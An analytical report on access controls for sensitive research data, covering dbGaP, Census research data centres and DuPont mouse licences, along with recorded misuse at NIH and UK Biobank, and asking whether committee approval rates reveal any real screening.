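The genetic epidemiologists surveyed in 2010 about their waits for dbGaP data were also asked whether they had avoided NIH's data-sharing policy. *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* reports that 21 respondents had applied for funding elsewhere to avoid the policy and 26 had decided not to apply to NIH because of it. Fourteen had done both, so 33 respondents, about 18%, had done at least one.

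These researchers were avoiding a duty to submit data, since NIH required the teams it funded to share their genome-wide data through dbGaP or a similar database. The survey provides little evidence about researchers who want another team's data but decide that requesting it is too much trouble. More than 100 respondents had never obtained data from dbGaP, but the published results don't show whether they had wanted any.

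Respondents cited limits on data sharing more often than paperwork as a reason for avoiding NIH funding. Sixteen said their participants' consent forms would not allow broad sharing, 13 said the law or their institution's rules prevented it, six did not trust the system, and only three said the procedure was too complicated. Respondents could give several reasons.

When researchers avoid depositing data, other researchers cannot request it. Seven respondents asked NIH to exempt them from depositing data, and NIH refused three. One of those three had explained that the American Indian tribes taking part would not agree to broad sharing. If such studies are done without NIH money, or not done at all, some populations will be missing from the database.

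Joly and colleagues suggest that in fields where open sharing is new, a well-designed controlled-access process might also persuade researchers to deposit more data, sooner, because it offers some protection to participants and to the teams that collected the data. A stricter process could therefore increase the supply of data while reducing the number of people who request it.

The survey is weak evidence of how common avoidance was. Only 175 of the society's 643 members (27%) completed it, and people with very good or bad experiences may have been more likely to answer. If none of the other members had avoided the policy, the true share of members who avoided it would be about 5%. The survey also predates NIH's 2014 policy and its 2025 security standard, which may have changed researchers' reasons for staying away.

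The survey's closest evidence on requests comes from the 80 people who had obtained dbGaP data, of whom 25 agreed that requesting data was easy and 39 disagreed. People who gave up before getting the data would probably have been more negative.

### Data the Santa Cruz group could not readily use

The childhood cancer group at Santa Cruz also kept going, though a less determined group might have given up. Learned and colleagues began seeking four datasets from St. Jude Children's Research Hospital in November 2017. The datasets contained more than 150 samples from children. The hospital moved the datasets to its own cloud platform, where users had to pay to analyse data. The first estimates for analysing just under 900 samples there, including others from the same project, exceeded $50,000. The platform company eventually agreed to a lower price for a pilot, and the group got access 12 months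 after its first request.

Getting data from a Canadian partner took more than six months. The partner believed that the Patriot Act, a US security law, prevented it from letting the group download raw files. The two sides needed new agreements and the approval of Canada's finance ministry.

Between June 2016 and August 2018, the group spent about 350 hours downloading and processing more than 166 samples that turned out to be too low in quality to use. It usually could not check the quality until it had permission and had downloaded the files. Applicants therefore have to decide whether to put in the time and effort before they know whether the data will be usable.

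The effort of applying matters most for small datasets. Of the group's 11,239 public samples, 9,806 came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, which mainly covers adult tumours. A consortium that collects children's brain tumours supplied only 29. If both applications took the same effort, each brain tumour sample would have taken more than 300 times as much work to obtain as each Atlas sample. A researcher with little time would sensibly skip the small collections, even though rare childhood cancers are often found only there. Learned and colleagues conclude that the process puts small, poorly funded projects at a disadvantage. However, they describe one group's experience and don't count projects that gave up.

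### Why raw comparisons mislead

One way to estimate how many would-be users do not apply is to compare the use of controlled data with the use of open data. Greenbaum and colleagues tried this in 2011, according to Joly and colleagues, whose own International Cancer Genome Consortium was one of the two projects compared. The consortium requires an application for its more sensitive data, while volunteers in the other project, the Personal Genome Project, post their own data openly. Greenbaum and colleagues compared the number of people who had viewed the Personal Genome Project's website with the number of research projects authorised to use the consortium's controlled data.

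Joly and colleagues replied that the two numbers measure different things. Someone can view a website out of curiosity, and one authorised project can have many users. The two collections also serve different purposes, since the consortium's data come from cancer patients. Joly and colleagues added that the comparison's method was unexplained and that its result might be uninformative.

The consortium's open portal had received more than 8,300 unique visitors in about a year, while its compliance office had approved 19 projects with 123 users in about two years. That is about 437 visitors for every approved project but only 67 for every approved user, so the comparison depends heavily on whether projects or users are counted. Neither ratio measures deterrence, because the visitors included the consortium's own staff and probably some journalists, and the portal offered many more open datasets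 than controlled ones.

Joly and colleagues suggested looking instead at The Cancer Genome Atlas, where controlled data made up about 13% of all data requested. This at least compares two kinds of data within one project, but it is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the available data was controlled. If that share was also 13%, the application process may have put off few people. If it was half, the process may have put off many, or researchers may have found the open data more useful.

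Raw comparisons can also make restrictions look good for research. *The Importance of Confidential Microdata for Economic Research* (Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero, 2026) compared 589 economics papers that used confidential Census data with about 91,000 that did not. The Census papers averaged 7.3 citations a year, against 4.0 for the others, and were almost twice as likely to appear in one of the five leading economics journals.

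Papers that use restricted data do better either because the data are unusually valuable or because unusually strong researchers get access. Among papers by the same author, those using Census data are still 50% more likely to appear in a top-five journal. This comparison removes differences between authors, but an author may only put up with the long approval process for her most promising ideas. A fair test needs access to become easier for some researchers and not others, for reasons unrelated to their ability or ideas.

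### When a Census data centre opens on campus

The Census Bureau's research data centres provide a test of this kind. Researchers once had to travel to the Bureau's headquarters near Washington, but between 1994 and 2019 the Bureau and its partners set up 31 centres around the country. Nagaraj and Tranchero used publications from 1990 to 2019 to follow 10,060 economists who did mainly empirical work. About a fifth worked at some point in the same place as an open centre.

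The study compares changes in an economist's output after a centre opened with changes among economists who had no centre. In simplified form, its model is

papers by a researcher in a year = β × (1 if she has gained local access, otherwise 0) + researcher effect + effect of her university's tier in that year + error

The researcher effect accounts for lasting differences between people, such as talent, and the tier effect accounts for changes that affect all universities of similar standing in a given year. The remaining difference, β, is the estimated effect of having a centre.

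This method could mislead if universities got centres just as their economists were becoming more productive. Nagaraj and Tranchero argue that this mostly did not happen. The National Science Foundation, which helped pay for new centres, wanted to spread them across the country. Stanford had to wait until 2010 because nearby Berkeley already had one. Openings also depended on local campaigners and on delays that could last years. Before the openings, the output of economists who later gained access showed no sign of growing faster than that of other economists.

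| Output per economist per year | Average | Estimated gain from a local centre | Increase over average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers using the confidential data | 0.005 | 0.006 | 116–118% |
| Papers citing research that used the data | 0.041 | 0.011–0.018 | 26–42% |
| Papers in leading journals | 0.126 | 0.023–0.024 | 18–19% |
| Papers cited in policy documents | 0.252 | 0.036 | 14% |

The largest percentage increase starts from a very low base. A department with 40 empirical economists would gain about one paper using the data every four years, but almost one paper in a leading journal every year, so the additional papers using the data can't explain most of the gain in leading-journal papers. When Nagaraj and Tranchero excluded everyone who had used the data, that gain fell by only about a fifth.

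They attribute the rest to awareness. Economists near a centre saw colleagues' work and moved towards similar topics and methods, sometimes using other administrative records. This explanation is less certain than the increase in data use, because something else might have helped applied economists at host universities. That is less likely because theoretical economists at the same universities did not become more productive, and departments with a centre did not grow or hire more star researchers. Empirical economists at nearby universities that did not host the centre also benefited.

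Some researchers who don't apply have never realised that the data would be useful to them. Chang-Tai Hsieh, then an economist at Berkeley, learned of the Census data from a graduate student, although Berkeley's centre had been open for years. He and Peter Klenow, at Stanford, used the data in a 2009 paper on how much output China and India lose when capital and labour go to less productive firms. By the end of 2019, more than 640 policy documents had cited the paper. Klenow told Nagaraj and Tranchero that he doubted he would have started it without a co-author at Berkeley, which is about 40 miles from Stanford.

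Most projects that never start leave no such trace. Administrators interviewed for the study said that a one-hour commute was enough to stop some researchers from applying. The publication data fit this account, since use of the confidential data fell by more than half at 50 miles from a centre.

Some of those researchers did other work instead. One interviewee, describing the choice between good data and slightly better Census data, asked, "do I really wanna wait nine months?" Others said economists could test many theories with German or Dutch records, which were easier to get. That reduces the loss to research but shifts attention away from questions about the United States.

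A centre costs up to about $185,000 a year to run. Nagaraj and Tranchero estimate that the additional economics papers justify this cost when four or five universities share a centre. Their estimate leaves out the benefits to other disciplines and any risk to privacy.

### When engineered mice became easier to get

A study of laboratory mice comes closer to measuring the effect of paperwork. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on two ways of engineering mice. An Oncomouse carries an added gene that makes it prone to cancer, while Cre-lox technology lets researchers switch off a chosen gene in a particular tissue. DuPont's licence required annual reports on experiments, restricted sharing between laboratories and gave the company part of the revenue from any later product. Few universities signed it. Some researchers swapped mice informally and risked a lawsuit.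 Making a mouse from scratch took at least 18 months.

NIH negotiated agreements with DuPont that removed most of these terms for academic researchers, for Cre-lox mice in July 1998 and for Oncomice a year later. Universities still had to accept a simple licence, but it was free and gave DuPont no claim on later discoveries. The Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit supplier, could now distribute Cre-lox mice. It had already been supplying Oncomice in defiance of DuPont.

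*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2008) tracked citations to 2,223 papers that had introduced new mice between 1992 and 1998. Researchers usually cite the original paper when they use a mouse, so citations are a rough measure of use. The study compared the DuPont mice with mice that stayed freely available, including "knock-out" mice, for which the University of Utah held a patent it did not enforce.

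After the agreements, annual citations to papers on the affected mice rose by 21% relative to the comparison group, so the old terms had suppressed about 17% of the citations these papers would otherwise have received (1 − 1/1.21). The effect grew from 15% through 2003 to 32% in 2004–2006, as would happen if new projects took time to start and then led to others.

Much of the increase came from newcomers. For Cre-lox mice, citations by senior authors who had never cited the paper before rose by 25%, while citations by previous users did not increase. Citations from new institutions rose by 20%, compared with 14% from institutions already using the mice. The old terms had therefore held back potential new users more than existing ones.

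Later estimates are larger. *Économie de la science* (Aghion, 2016), a set of lecture slides, gives an overall increase in citations of 30%, with 47% for Cre-lox mice and 27% for Oncomice. The Cre-lox figure is uncertain because the sample included only 28 papers on those mice. Citations by new senior authors rose by 38%, while the increase among previous users was too small to distinguish from chance. When the analysis allowed a separate trend for the affected mice, the immediate increase fell to about 15%, and citations then grew about 5% faster each year. New and previous users also differed much less in this analysis, so the overall increase is better established than the difference between the two groups.

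Easier access could also have discouraged scientists from creating new mice, since they would have less control over them. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016), the published version of the study, found no decline in the creation of new mice.

### What this implies about committee review

Neither study measured the effect of removing a committee, because neither change removed one.

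| | Census data centres | Engineered mice |
|---|---|---|
| What became easier | Reaching a secure room | Licence terms and, for Cre-lox, supply |
| What remained | Project review, background check and review of results | A simple free licence |
| Measured effect | 116–118% more papers using the data | 21–30% more citations |
| Main limitation | Also made researchers more aware of the data | Also removed DuPont's claims on later products |

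In the Census study, the researchers who started using the data after a centre opened were willing to go through review, but distance or lack of awareness had kept them away. The study can't show how many others would have applied if the Bureau had dropped its review. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show whether the current rules help or hinder research.

The mouse study is more relevant to the terms that applicants must accept. The annual reports and limits on sharing that DuPont required resemble NIH's conditions. But DuPont also asked for a share of profits, which access committees do not usually do, so removing their paperwork might have a smaller effect than removing DuPont's licence. However, some researchers had already avoided that licence through informal swaps, which would reduce the measured effect. DuPont's terms also protected its commercial interests,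 so the study does not test whether the benefits of a restriction that protects patients outweigh its harm to research.

The two studies do show that losses before an application can be larger than losses from refusals. Suppose 100 researchers could make good use of a dataset, but distance, delay or cost stops 50 of them from applying. If the committee approves 80% of the rest, 40 get the data. The published approval rate is 80%, but 60 of the 100 researchers go without, only ten of them because they were refused. Approving every application would help those ten but not the other 50, unless a reputation for easy approval persuaded more people to apply.

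### Who is lost

Poorly funded researchers are the clearest case of people who do not apply. A researcher who lives far from a Census centre can pay an assistant to do the work on site, once the assistant has passed the background check. Nagaraj and Tranchero found that among researchers more than five miles from a centre, it was mostly those with external funding who used the data. Researchers whose universities did not help pay for a centre usually also had to pay a fee of $15,000 to $20,000 a year.

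Junior researchers have only a few years to earn a permanent post, and one interviewee called it "dangerous" for a first-year assistant professor to rely on Census data to get tenure. Those who had started using the data as graduate students were better placed. Long waits may therefore favour students whose supervisors already have access, and those students are likely to be at well-resourced universities.

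Publication records up to 2019 fit this pattern. Nagaraj and colleagues found that 59% of papers using Census data had an author who had already published in a top-five economics journal, compared with 38% of other papers. The difference remained after they accounted for field, year, number of authors and seniority. Authors from the ten leading departments appeared on 42% of the Census papers and 35% of the others, a much smaller gap. Only 525 of the 17,820 economists in the sample had used the data. These figures cover only finished papers, so they can't show whether less established researchers never applied, failed to get approval, or got the data and published nothing.

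Foreign researchers are harder to study. Both Nagaraj studies cover only researchers based in the United States, so they miss foreign economists who might have used Census data and anyone who left the country to work with more accessible records. European users of dbGaP had trouble identifying a signing official, which makes sense because an organisation without NIH funding may have nobody in that role.

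These studies provide almost no evidence about companies. Only one respondent to the genetics survey worked in industry. NIH's agreements on mice covered academic and other non-profit research, and just 2.5% of citations in the 2008 mouse study came from papers written entirely by private-sector authors. The approval records show that companies get cancer trial data from NIH, but not how many others decided not to apply.

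Better evidence would have to come from people who have not applied. *Expanding Equitable Access to Restricted-Use Data through Federal Statistical Research Data Centers* (America's DataHub, 2023) describes a project to study what prospective users of the Census centres need, followed by a pilot that would offer funding to underserved communities and institutions. If the pilot assigned its funding by lottery, it could show how many more people apply when they are offered funding.

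In 2019 the Census Bureau also began letting a few researchers work remotely, as long as their projects did not use tax records, and it expanded the program during the pandemic. Remote access could help researchers who can't afford an assistant or manage a long commute, but it does less for a junior researcher who can't wait months for approval.

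## Misuse by people who were approved

By July 2018, NIH had approved 42,292 requests and recorded 38 policy violations, about one for every 1,100 approvals. Approved users caused 17 of the violations, and nearly all the rest were mistakes by NIH or by institutions submitting data. The best-documented cases of deliberate misuse came later. A group that wanted to study race and intelligence obtained data on thousands of American children through an NIH-approved professor, and in April 2026 sellers offered UK Biobank data on a Chinese shopping site. In both cases, the data holder acted after outsiders raised the alarm.

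### Who caused NIH's 38 violations

NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* describes 38 cases in a few lines each, along with NIH's response. NIH groups the cases by the rule involved, which makes some of its own mistakes hard to spot. NIH's software or committees caused 11 of the 24 cases under "Research or Data Access". Sorting the cases by who made the mistake makes NIH's share easier to see.

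| Who made the mistake | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Approved users | 17 | Research outside the approved request (7), data shared, sent or posted improperly (5), results released too early (4), a move to a new institution without a new request (1) |
| Institutions submitting data | 8 | For example, including people who had not agreed to broad sharing |
| NIH's systems | 8 | For example, releasing the wrong dataset or swapping two consent groups |
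| Data access committees | 4 | For example, approving a request that conflicted with the data use limitations |
| A user's institution | 1 | A security weakness, which the user found before anyone exploited it |

Two of the submission errors also involved faulty filtering, so they could be classed differently. In one, a researcher uploaded human DNA sequences to an open database while the NIH filter that should have stopped the upload was switched off.

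Better review of applicants would clearly have prevented the four committee errors, but only two of them led to the release of data to someone whose request the committee should have refused. In the third, the committee had not checked whether an applicant who had worked on the original study could identify its participants, and it later confirmed that the applicant could not. In the fourth, the request did not name an IT director.

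The seven users who did unapproved research are harder to classify. A more thorough review might have caught any who planned it when they applied, but not those who thought of it after approval. NIH's summaries don't show when each user decided to do it, so better review of applicants could have prevented between 4 and 11 of the 38 violations.

None of the 38 entries describes an attempt to identify a participant, sell data or apply under a false name. Several look like carelessness. One user emailed unencrypted data to colleagues who also had approval, and another gave data to a journal that had asked for them during peer review.

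One institution mistakenly submitted data from 77 participants who had not consented to broad sharing, and 64 approved users downloaded the data before anyone noticed. NIH required all 64 to destroy their copies and any resulting analyses. NIH says they confirmed doing so, but it had no way to check every computer.

NIH suspended 14 of the 17 users who broke the rules, for one to six months. Three of the six longest suspensions were for publishing or presenting results before an embargo ended. These embargoes give the researchers who collected the data time to publish first, and NIH says breaking one does not affect the protection of participants. NIH gave the same six-month suspension to a user who put data on a website, where three unapproved people downloaded them.

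### Why the counts don't give a misuse rate

NIH puts violations at 0.1% of approved requests. *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’* (McIntire, 2026), a more recent New York Times investigation, found at least 63 incidents since 2007. NIH said it had approved more than 92,000 requests in that time, which gives a rate of about 0.07%.

The two counts probably cover different things, so the lower figure doesn't show that users became more careful. NIH gave GAO details of 40 confirmed violations between July 2018 and May 2024. Ten of these were failures to cite an NIH database in a paper, which GAO did not consider data management or security violations. Adding the 40 to NIH's earlier 38 and leaving out the ten citation cases and the five embargo cases gives exactly 63. If the newspaper counted this way, its total stops in May 2024, while the count of approvals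 runs more than a year longer.

The number of approvals is also uncertain, because NIH doesn't always count requests the same way. The roughly 36,800 approvals in fiscal year 2023 would make up 40% of the 92,000 since 2007.

A bigger problem is that nobody knows how many violations go unnoticed. According to GAO, NIH learned of the 40 later violations from annual renewal and close-out reports, researchers who reported themselves, and whistleblowers. It did not proactively audit whether users encrypted the data or restricted access to their servers, and it checked an institution's security only when it had reason to suspect an incident. NIH officials said the volume of research made comprehensive checks difficult. GAO concluded that NIH may be missing violations that researchers do not report.

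The number of recorded breaches depends on how many occur and what share of them NIH finds out about:

recorded breaches = actual breaches × share detected

NIH detected 17 breaches by approved users up to July 2018, or 0.04% of approved requests. If it detected only one in ten, there were actually 170 (0.4%), and if one in a hundred, 1,700 (4%). NIH's records don't show what share it detected. The published rate of 0.1% is too high for known misuse by approved users because it includes violations by submitters and by NIH itself, but it could be far too low for actual misuse if many breaches went undetected.

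Counting requests also makes misuse look rarer than counting people would. NIH's latest estimate is four requests per investigator, so the 42,292 approvals would represent about 10,600 investigators. If a different investigator was responsible for each of the 17 breaches, the breach rate would be 0.16% of investigators, compared with 0.04% of requests.

NIH's penalties can also affect how many breaches users report. The agency imposed penalties in only eight of the 40 later cases and often spared researchers who reported a mistake and quickly corrected it. Earlier, it had suspended two users, one for two months and the other for six, even though they reported within 24 hours that they had uploaded data to outside services. Leniency probably encourages honest users to come forward, but someone who deliberately breaks the rules has little reason to report it whether or not NIH is lenient.

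NIH's All of Us programme, which is collecting health data and DNA from at least a million people in the United States, monitors users more closely. Researchers must analyse the data on a cloud platform. GAO reports that the programme carries out random audits and that the platform automatically alerts staff when someone moves a large amount of data. However, FedScoop reports that a government inspector general found NIH had not made sure the organisation running the data centre appropriately limited access.

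### The child brain studies

The clearest known case of an applicant's stated purpose hiding the real one involves Bryan Pesta, then a professor at Cleveland State University, who obtained data from two studies of children through NIH. The Philadelphia Neurodevelopmental Cohort collected brain scans, test results and DNA from about 9,500 young people. The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study has followed more than 11,000 children across the United States.

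In April 2018 Pesta requested the Philadelphia data to study sex differences in cognitive ability. McIntire reports that Pesta was working with a group interested in race and intelligence. Emails disclosed in a later lawsuit show that one member, a graduate student, had proposed the sex-differences topic as a way to get the data, because the group did not expect NIH to approve its real subject. Pesta denies misleading NIH.

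The request met the usual conditions. Pesta was a full professor, his university backed the application, and the stated purpose was ordinary research. The other members of the group were not eligible to apply. A reviewer who only compares the research statement with the data use limitations cannot tell that the applicant intends to study something else.

However, Pesta sent NIH two more requests that year, which Judge Helene White (2025) describes in *Pesta v. Cleveland State Univ. et al*. In July he proposed to study ancestry and mental health. In September he proposed to study genetic scores for several traits, including intelligence, and said he would analyse white and African American participants separately. That month he also asked his university for paid leave to research why some groups of people are smarter than others, and the university approved the leave. By then both NIH and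 the university had descriptions much closer to the group's actual research than the first request was.

In August 2019 Pesta and three co-authors published a paper arguing that genetics partly explains differences in intelligence between African Americans and European Americans. Mainstream geneticists rejected the group's work as biased and unscientific. Other researchers complained, and in September NIH ordered Pesta to stop using the Philadelphia data and began an investigation.

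While the investigation continued, NIH kept approving his requests. White notes that NIH renewed one of his Philadelphia projects after the September order. According to McIntire, NIH also gave him the ABCD data about a year after that order. NIH did not respond when the newspaper asked why. A different committee may have approved the second request without knowing about the investigation.

In May 2021, 20 months after the stop order, NIH found three violations. Pesta had done research on intelligence that did not match his July 2018 request, uploaded data to an outside server in the Netherlands without permission, and failed to report the 2019 paper when he renewed a project. He called the upload an oversight and argued that his later request covered the research on intelligence. NIH rejected his appeal that August. It also cited further violations, because the graduate student appeared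 to have the data and had refused to destroy them.

NIH's findings were narrower than the public criticism. NIH noted the complaint that the 2019 paper departed from all three requests, but its own finding about the research's stated purpose concerned a different paper and only one of the requests. The case suggests that breaches of specific terms, such as an unauthorised upload, are easier to prove than a false statement of purpose.

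NIH revoked Pesta's access and barred him from its controlled data for three years. Cleveland State's provost called this the most serious sanction NIH had ever imposed on a principal investigator. The ban was six times as long as the longest suspension recorded up to 2018. The university dismissed him in 2022, and a federal appeals court upheld the judgment in its favor in November 2025.

NIH could stop Pesta from requesting more data, but it could not get back the copies of the ABCD data that others in the group already held. Pesta had not yet published anything from the data when NIH cut off his access, but McIntire reports that members of the group have since used them in at least 16 papers. Pesta told university investigators that he had destroyed the data as instructed, but he could not rule out that the graduate student had made a copy.

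Publication also exposed the group. In an email, another member argued that analyses they never published would still be useful for testing their beliefs privately. Checks on papers and progress reports would miss these analyses.

### How the ABCD Study and NIH responded

The ABCD Study did not tell participants about the misuse until the newspaper reported it. Several families told McIntire that the study should have told them itself, and that they would not have joined if they had known their data could be used this way. In its response, *Good open science improves the lives of America's youth*, the study said it had not wanted to draw attention to faulty claims, most of which had appeared in obscure outlets. It had alerted NIH and journal editors and published guidelines on responsible use. It also stressed that nobody had obtained names or other information that directly identifies participants.

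The study also disputed that Pesta had published 16 articles using its data. It said he had published none and that the person he shared the data with was responsible. McIntire attributes the papers to the group as a whole, so the two accounts differ less than the study's response suggests. McIntire and the study both say that Pesta gave NIH misleading information, which he denies, and that someone without approval got the data.

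The study argues that technical safeguards cannot prevent people from misinterpreting data. That is true of users who stay within their approved purpose and reach poor conclusions, but it is a weaker defence here because the study itself says Pesta used the data for purposes outside his application.

NIH has since tightened access. Applicants for ABCD data must complete training and pass a test on responsible use. They must also belong to an approved institution and have no history of data misuse or scientific misconduct, according to the ABCD Study. The check for past misconduct is the most relevant to this case, but it would have stopped the second approval only if it also covered open investigations.

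A former NIH official and the study's co-director, Terry Jernigan, told McIntire that in a separate incident in 2024, a researcher in China obtained ABCD data by falsely claiming to work at an American university. NIH says it responded with further changes that will prevent this from happening again. The case shows how someone willing to lie can get around a rule based on location. GAO reported that none of the 40 violations it reviewed involved a country of concern, so NIH probably discovered this one after May 2024 or left it out of that count.

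In September 2025 NIH set new standards for its controlled-access repositories, which had to meet them in full from 25 February 2026. Repositories must verify the identities of researchers and institutions and keep logs that NIH can use to investigate incidents. NIH staff also have standard procedures for spotting suspicious users. GAO now lists its recommendation on monitoring as implemented, which means the procedures exist. It will take time to learn how many breaches they detect.

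NIH discourages "stigmatizing research", and in early 2025 it revised its description of the term for one large genetic database. McIntire reports that the new version no longer mentions skin colour, ancestry or ethnicity. This change may make research like the group's easier to approve.

### UK Biobank data offered for sale

UK Biobank holds health data on about 500,000 British volunteers and examines applicants more closely than NIH does. It checks each researcher's background, screens researchers and institutions against sanctions lists, and requires institutions to have a record of legitimate health research. Despite these checks, people offered its data for sale in April 2026.

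On 14 April an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, alerted UK Biobank to a listing on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff then reviewed more than 160 listings. Most offered either help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer data on individual participants, including one that described records for all 500,000 participants. The data did not include names or addresses. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data.

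UK Biobank (2026), a report by a committee of its board, traces two of the listings to approved projects at Chinese hospitals. Both project leaders said that someone not registered on the project, a postgraduate researcher in one case and a temporary employee in the other, had got in through a registered colleague's account. If the leaders are right, the sellers had never applied for access, so UK Biobank had never vetted them.

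The third listing is still unexplained. Its screenshot showed participant codes that UK Biobank had issued to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, but a dataset the hospital obtained from the seller matched a different project, led from Shanghai. UK Biobank banned the Beijing hospital and its main collaborator while it kept investigating, and said it might reconsider the bans. It also banned the two hospitals linked to the other listings. The committee acknowledges that it relied heavily on the institutions' own accounts and had little opportunity to verify them.

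The sellers were able to export the data because UK Biobank let researchers download their results and had no system to check whether those files contained data on individuals. Since 2024 it has required nearly all new projects to use its online platform, which blocks downloads of the original data files but not of results. The platform's operator looked for unusual downloads only after they had happened. UK Biobank searched for its data online but missed the listings. An independent adviser to the committee concluded that without the tip-off, UK Biobank might never have known about them.

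Collins, the chief executive of UK Biobank, told participants in April that UK Biobank would limit the size of exported files and check exports every day for suspicious behaviour. The committee said the platform should stay closed until UK Biobank could also check the contents of exported files. Doing this by hand would take more than 80 full-time employees at the platform's current scale. UK Biobank is buying an automated system, which it expects to finish in the second quarter of 2027.

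The committee also recommended a dedicated security team, a full review of how UK Biobank approves researchers, and stronger sanctions. The UK's data protection regulator is looking into whether anyone outside UK Biobank committed a criminal offence.

Closing the platform hindered researchers far more than the ordinary application process does. UK Biobank notified 28,582 researchers on 23 April that it had suspended their access, and initially expected to reopen in early May. Some researchers reported missed or threatened thesis deadlines and conference submissions. In *UKB-RAP*, chief executive Collins announced a phased return from September and warned of sanctions for breaking the agreement. By mid-November the platform had not reopened. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that an outside security firm had confirmed that the platform met the requirements, but UK Biobank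 was waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control national health data. UK Biobank had also stopped accepting applications for new projects and hoped to start accepting them again in late 2026.

The new controls will do little about data that researchers have already downloaded. Between 2012 and mid-2024, more than 4,000 projects downloaded data from UK Biobank. About 700 institutions with expired agreements have not confirmed that they deleted the data, and about 1,200 projects could still legitimately hold copies in April 2026. Some researchers have accidentally posted participants' data when publishing their analysis code. The committee wants UK Biobank to obtain confirmation of deletion and audit the highest-risk institutions.

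By 22 May, 158 of the about 425,000 participants whom UK Biobank could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing because of the listings. That is slightly fewer than the 166 who left after earlier news reports about Chinese researchers using the data. UK Biobank says it knows of no participant who has been identified without their cooperation.

medConfidential, a privacy campaign group, calls the committee's report neither comprehensive nor forensic in *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again*. A scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre thought the report struck the right balance between security and research. The committee was not fully independent, because its chair also leads UK Biobank's audit and risk committee and its secretary is UK Biobank's top lawyer. But it published several findings that reflect badly on UK Biobank, including the missing checks on exported files and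 the 700 unconfirmed deletions.

### A group that UK Biobank turned away

UK Biobank's application review stopped members of the same network that got American data through NIH. McIntire cites a 2024 Guardian report that UK Biobank had blocked a Danish blogger and his European colleagues because they were "not bona fide researchers". The blogger was one of Pesta's co-authors on the 2019 paper.

This refusal is better evidence of screening than the ordinary refusals over forms and consent. UK Biobank credits its in-depth vetting of each applicant. When the group later claimed to have used its data anyway, UK Biobank concluded that the group had most likely used summary statistics that anyone can download. If so, the refusal kept the group from getting individual participants' records.

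But the two systems had different applicants. The people UK Biobank refused had no credible research post, and NIH's eligibility rules would have excluded them too. The US application came from a tenured professor with his university's support. The refusal shows that a committee can recognise applicants with poor credentials and a public record of this kind of work, but not that UK Biobank would have refused the professor.

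### What could have stopped each kind of case

The table sorts the violations NIH recorded by the kind of safeguard that could have helped. The first column of figures comes from NIH's 38 case summaries and the second from GAO's broader categories. The table leaves out seven of the later cases, which GAO lists as "other".

| Violation | To July 2018 | July 2018 to May 2024 | Review at entry | Monitoring | Sanctions |
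|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research outside the approved purpose or data use limitations | 7 | 10 | Only if planned from the start | Yes, by comparing papers with requests | Could deter |
| Data shared, sent or posted improperly | 5 | 3 | Unlikely | Yes, if the data stay on a monitored platform | Could deter |
| Security weakness or breach | 1 | 7 | Yes, if someone inspects the systems | Yes | Little effect |
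| Error in submitted data | 8 | 3 | No, the submission needs checking | Can limit the spread | Little effect |
| Error in NIH's systems | 8 | Not given | No | Yes, through software audits | No |
| Committee error | 4 | Not given | Yes | Can catch it afterwards | No |
| Early publication, missing citation or unreported move | 5 | 10 | No | Yes | Could deter |

Security problems rose from one case in the earlier period to seven in the later one. Better reporting may explain some of the increase, but the increase is still the best evidence in these records for the costly security standard that NIH introduced in 2025. The standard would not address the 17 cases in which users went beyond their approved purpose or the data use limitations.

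In the child brain case, a more sceptical committee might have questioned the first request. NIH could have protected the second dataset more simply, by putting the applicant's new requests on hold during its investigation. This would have required only a list of applicants under investigation that every committee could see, and it would not have delayed other researchers. Monitoring detected the misuse only after the group had published, and the sanction did not affect people who already had copies.

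A proper identity check before approval could have stopped the researcher who invented an American affiliation, and an email to the university might have been enough. Sanctions would have little effect on someone who applied under false pretences from a country where NIH no longer approves institutions.

Stricter vetting would have helped least with the UK Biobank listings, because in two of the three cases the people who reportedly exported the data were using other people's accounts. Checking files before they left the platform could have stopped all three exports. The threat of a ban might persuade a hospital to guard its accounts more carefully, but a temporary employee has much less to lose from a ban than researchers whose projects depend on the data.

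## Whether a high approval rate shows that nobody is screened

A high approval rate does not show that nobody is screened. When few applicants intend misuse, the rate is almost the same whether a committee refuses all of those applicants or approves most of them. The process may also discourage people from applying, but waiting and paperwork don't necessarily discourage the dangerous ones.

### What the overall rate can reveal

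Let p be the share of applicants who apply in bad faith, meaning that they already plan to break the conditions. The committee approves a share g of legitimate applicants and a share b of bad-faith ones, so

overall approval rate = (1 − p)g + pb

The ratio b/g measures how well the committee screens, from 0 if it admits no bad-faith applicants to 1 if it admits them as readily as everyone else. The formula multiplies b by p, so when p is small, even a large change in b barely changes the overall approval rate.

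Suppose 1,000 people apply, five of them in bad faith, and the committee approves 95% of the legitimate applicants.

| Bad-faith applicants approved | b/g | Overall approval rate | Bad-faith share of those approved | Bad-faith share of those refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (b = 0) | 0 | 94.5% | 0% | 9.1% |
| Four of the five (b = 0.8) | 0.84 | 94.9% | 0.42% | 2.0% |
| Same rate as everyone else (b = 0.95) | 1 | 95.0% | 0.50% | 0.50% |

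The overall approval rates under perfect and very weak screening differ by 0.4 percentage points, while chance alone would typically move the rate by about 0.7 points between groups of 1,000 applicants. Counting more applicants would reduce that noise, but the rate still wouldn't show how well a committee screens, because g, the approval rate for legitimate applicants, is also unknown. A committee that approved 95.4% of legitimate applicants and no bad-faith ones would also report 94.9%.

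The refused applicants are more informative. Bad-faith applicants make up 9% of refusals if screening catches all five of them, and 2% if it catches only one. But with about 50 refusals, that is a difference of only four people.

Unless a committee approves everyone, its overall approval rate can't show whether its decisions stop bad-faith applicants. The International Cancer Genome Consortium approved all 19 projects it decided on in its first two years, so if any of those applicants acted in bad faith, the decision did not stop them. NIH's committees left about 22% of requests unapproved in 2023, and those could have included every bad-faith request or none. A low approval rate doesn't show that a committee is screening applicants either, since it could be refusing people at random.

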